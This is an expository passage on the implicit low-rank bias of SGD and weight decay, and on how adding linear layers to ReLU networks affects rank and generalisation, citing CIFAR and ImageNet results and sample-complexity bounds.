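Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that SGD's bias towards low-rank weight matrices is stronger with smaller batches, larger steps or stronger weight decay. A simple count suggests why. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step shrinks old updates by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ, so the weights consist mainly of the last 1/(2ηλ) or so updates and have rank at most roughly B/(2ηλ). But with B = 16, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this limit is 160,000, far more than the width of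 most layers, so the count gives the right direction for the effect but not its size. It also does not involve depth.

Yunis trained a fully connected network to zero error on either true or random labels. Even without weight decay, the middle layers ended at a much lower rank with the true labels. Low rank here reflects regularities in the data as well as the network's bias towards low rank, so a correlation between low rank and good generalisation does not show that low rank causes good generalisation.

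### Adding linear layers to a ReLU network

Adding ReLU layers changes which functions a network can compute, so it can't isolate the effect of depth on training. Replacing a weight matrix with a product of several matrices adds depth without changing that set of functions, as long as none of the matrices is too narrow. Multiplying them together after training gives a network of the original size.

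The representation cost of a single matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, so it is 2 whether the singular values are 1 and 1 or √2 and 0. If a product of three matrices replaces the single matrix, the representation costs become 6 and about 3.8. The extra linear layers therefore create a preference for low rank that the single matrix lacks.

Huh and colleagues tried this on a six-layer convolutional network. The table gives its test accuracy in per cent when they replaced each layer with a product of several.

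| Matrices per original layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, but stays above the original in every row. Expanding only the fully connected layers, to eight matrices each, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.9 per cent, below the original. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, doubling the layers raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in an eight-layer network, 0.9 in a ten-layer network and 0.4 in an 18-layer network. Networks with 34 or more layers did not improve.

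These results show that depth can improve generalisation without expanding the set of functions a network can represent, but they don't show that low rank is the reason. Explicit rank penalties helped much less on CIFAR-100, where penalising the nuclear norm added 1.1 points and penalising the effective rank added 0.2, compared with 6.5 for using four matrices per layer. Huh and colleagues suggest that the extra layers combine a bias of the architecture with a bias of gradient descent, which a penalty may not reproduce. Extra layers also rescale the gradients, which could improve training for reasons unrelated to rank.

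*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) comes closer to testing the role of rank by using labels that depend on only a few known directions of the input. Networks with extra linear layers depended on fewer directions than networks without them, and those directions were closer to the true ones. The extra layers improved test error most when there were few examples. With unlimited data, they cannot improve the rate at which the error shrinks, because two-layer networks already achieve the best possible rate. Adding ReLU layers instead produced neither the bias towards fewer directions nor better generalisation.

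### Why test error can fall and then rise

If depth lowers rank, the best depth should depend on the rank of the target. In one of Huh and colleagues' least-squares experiments, networks of every depth fitted the training data exactly, but those with four or eight layers had the lowest test error. Their effective rank was also closest to the task's, while shallower networks had a higher effective rank than the task and deeper ones had a lower one. This matches Jacot's prediction of an intermediate range of depths, although that theory assumes weight decay and global minima.

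The trend also depends on the task: in the neural collapse experiments, lower effective rank tended to go with worse generalisation.

Theoretical guarantees reflect the same trade-off. For a ReLU network of width w whose weight matrices have rank r, the number of examples that Ledent and colleagues need for a given accuracy is of order

w r L²,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the weights. At width 1,000, reducing the rank from 1,000 to 10 cuts this number a hundredfold. But doubling the depth at a fixed rank quadruples it, so the extra layers improve the guarantee only if they reduce the rank by more than a factor of four.
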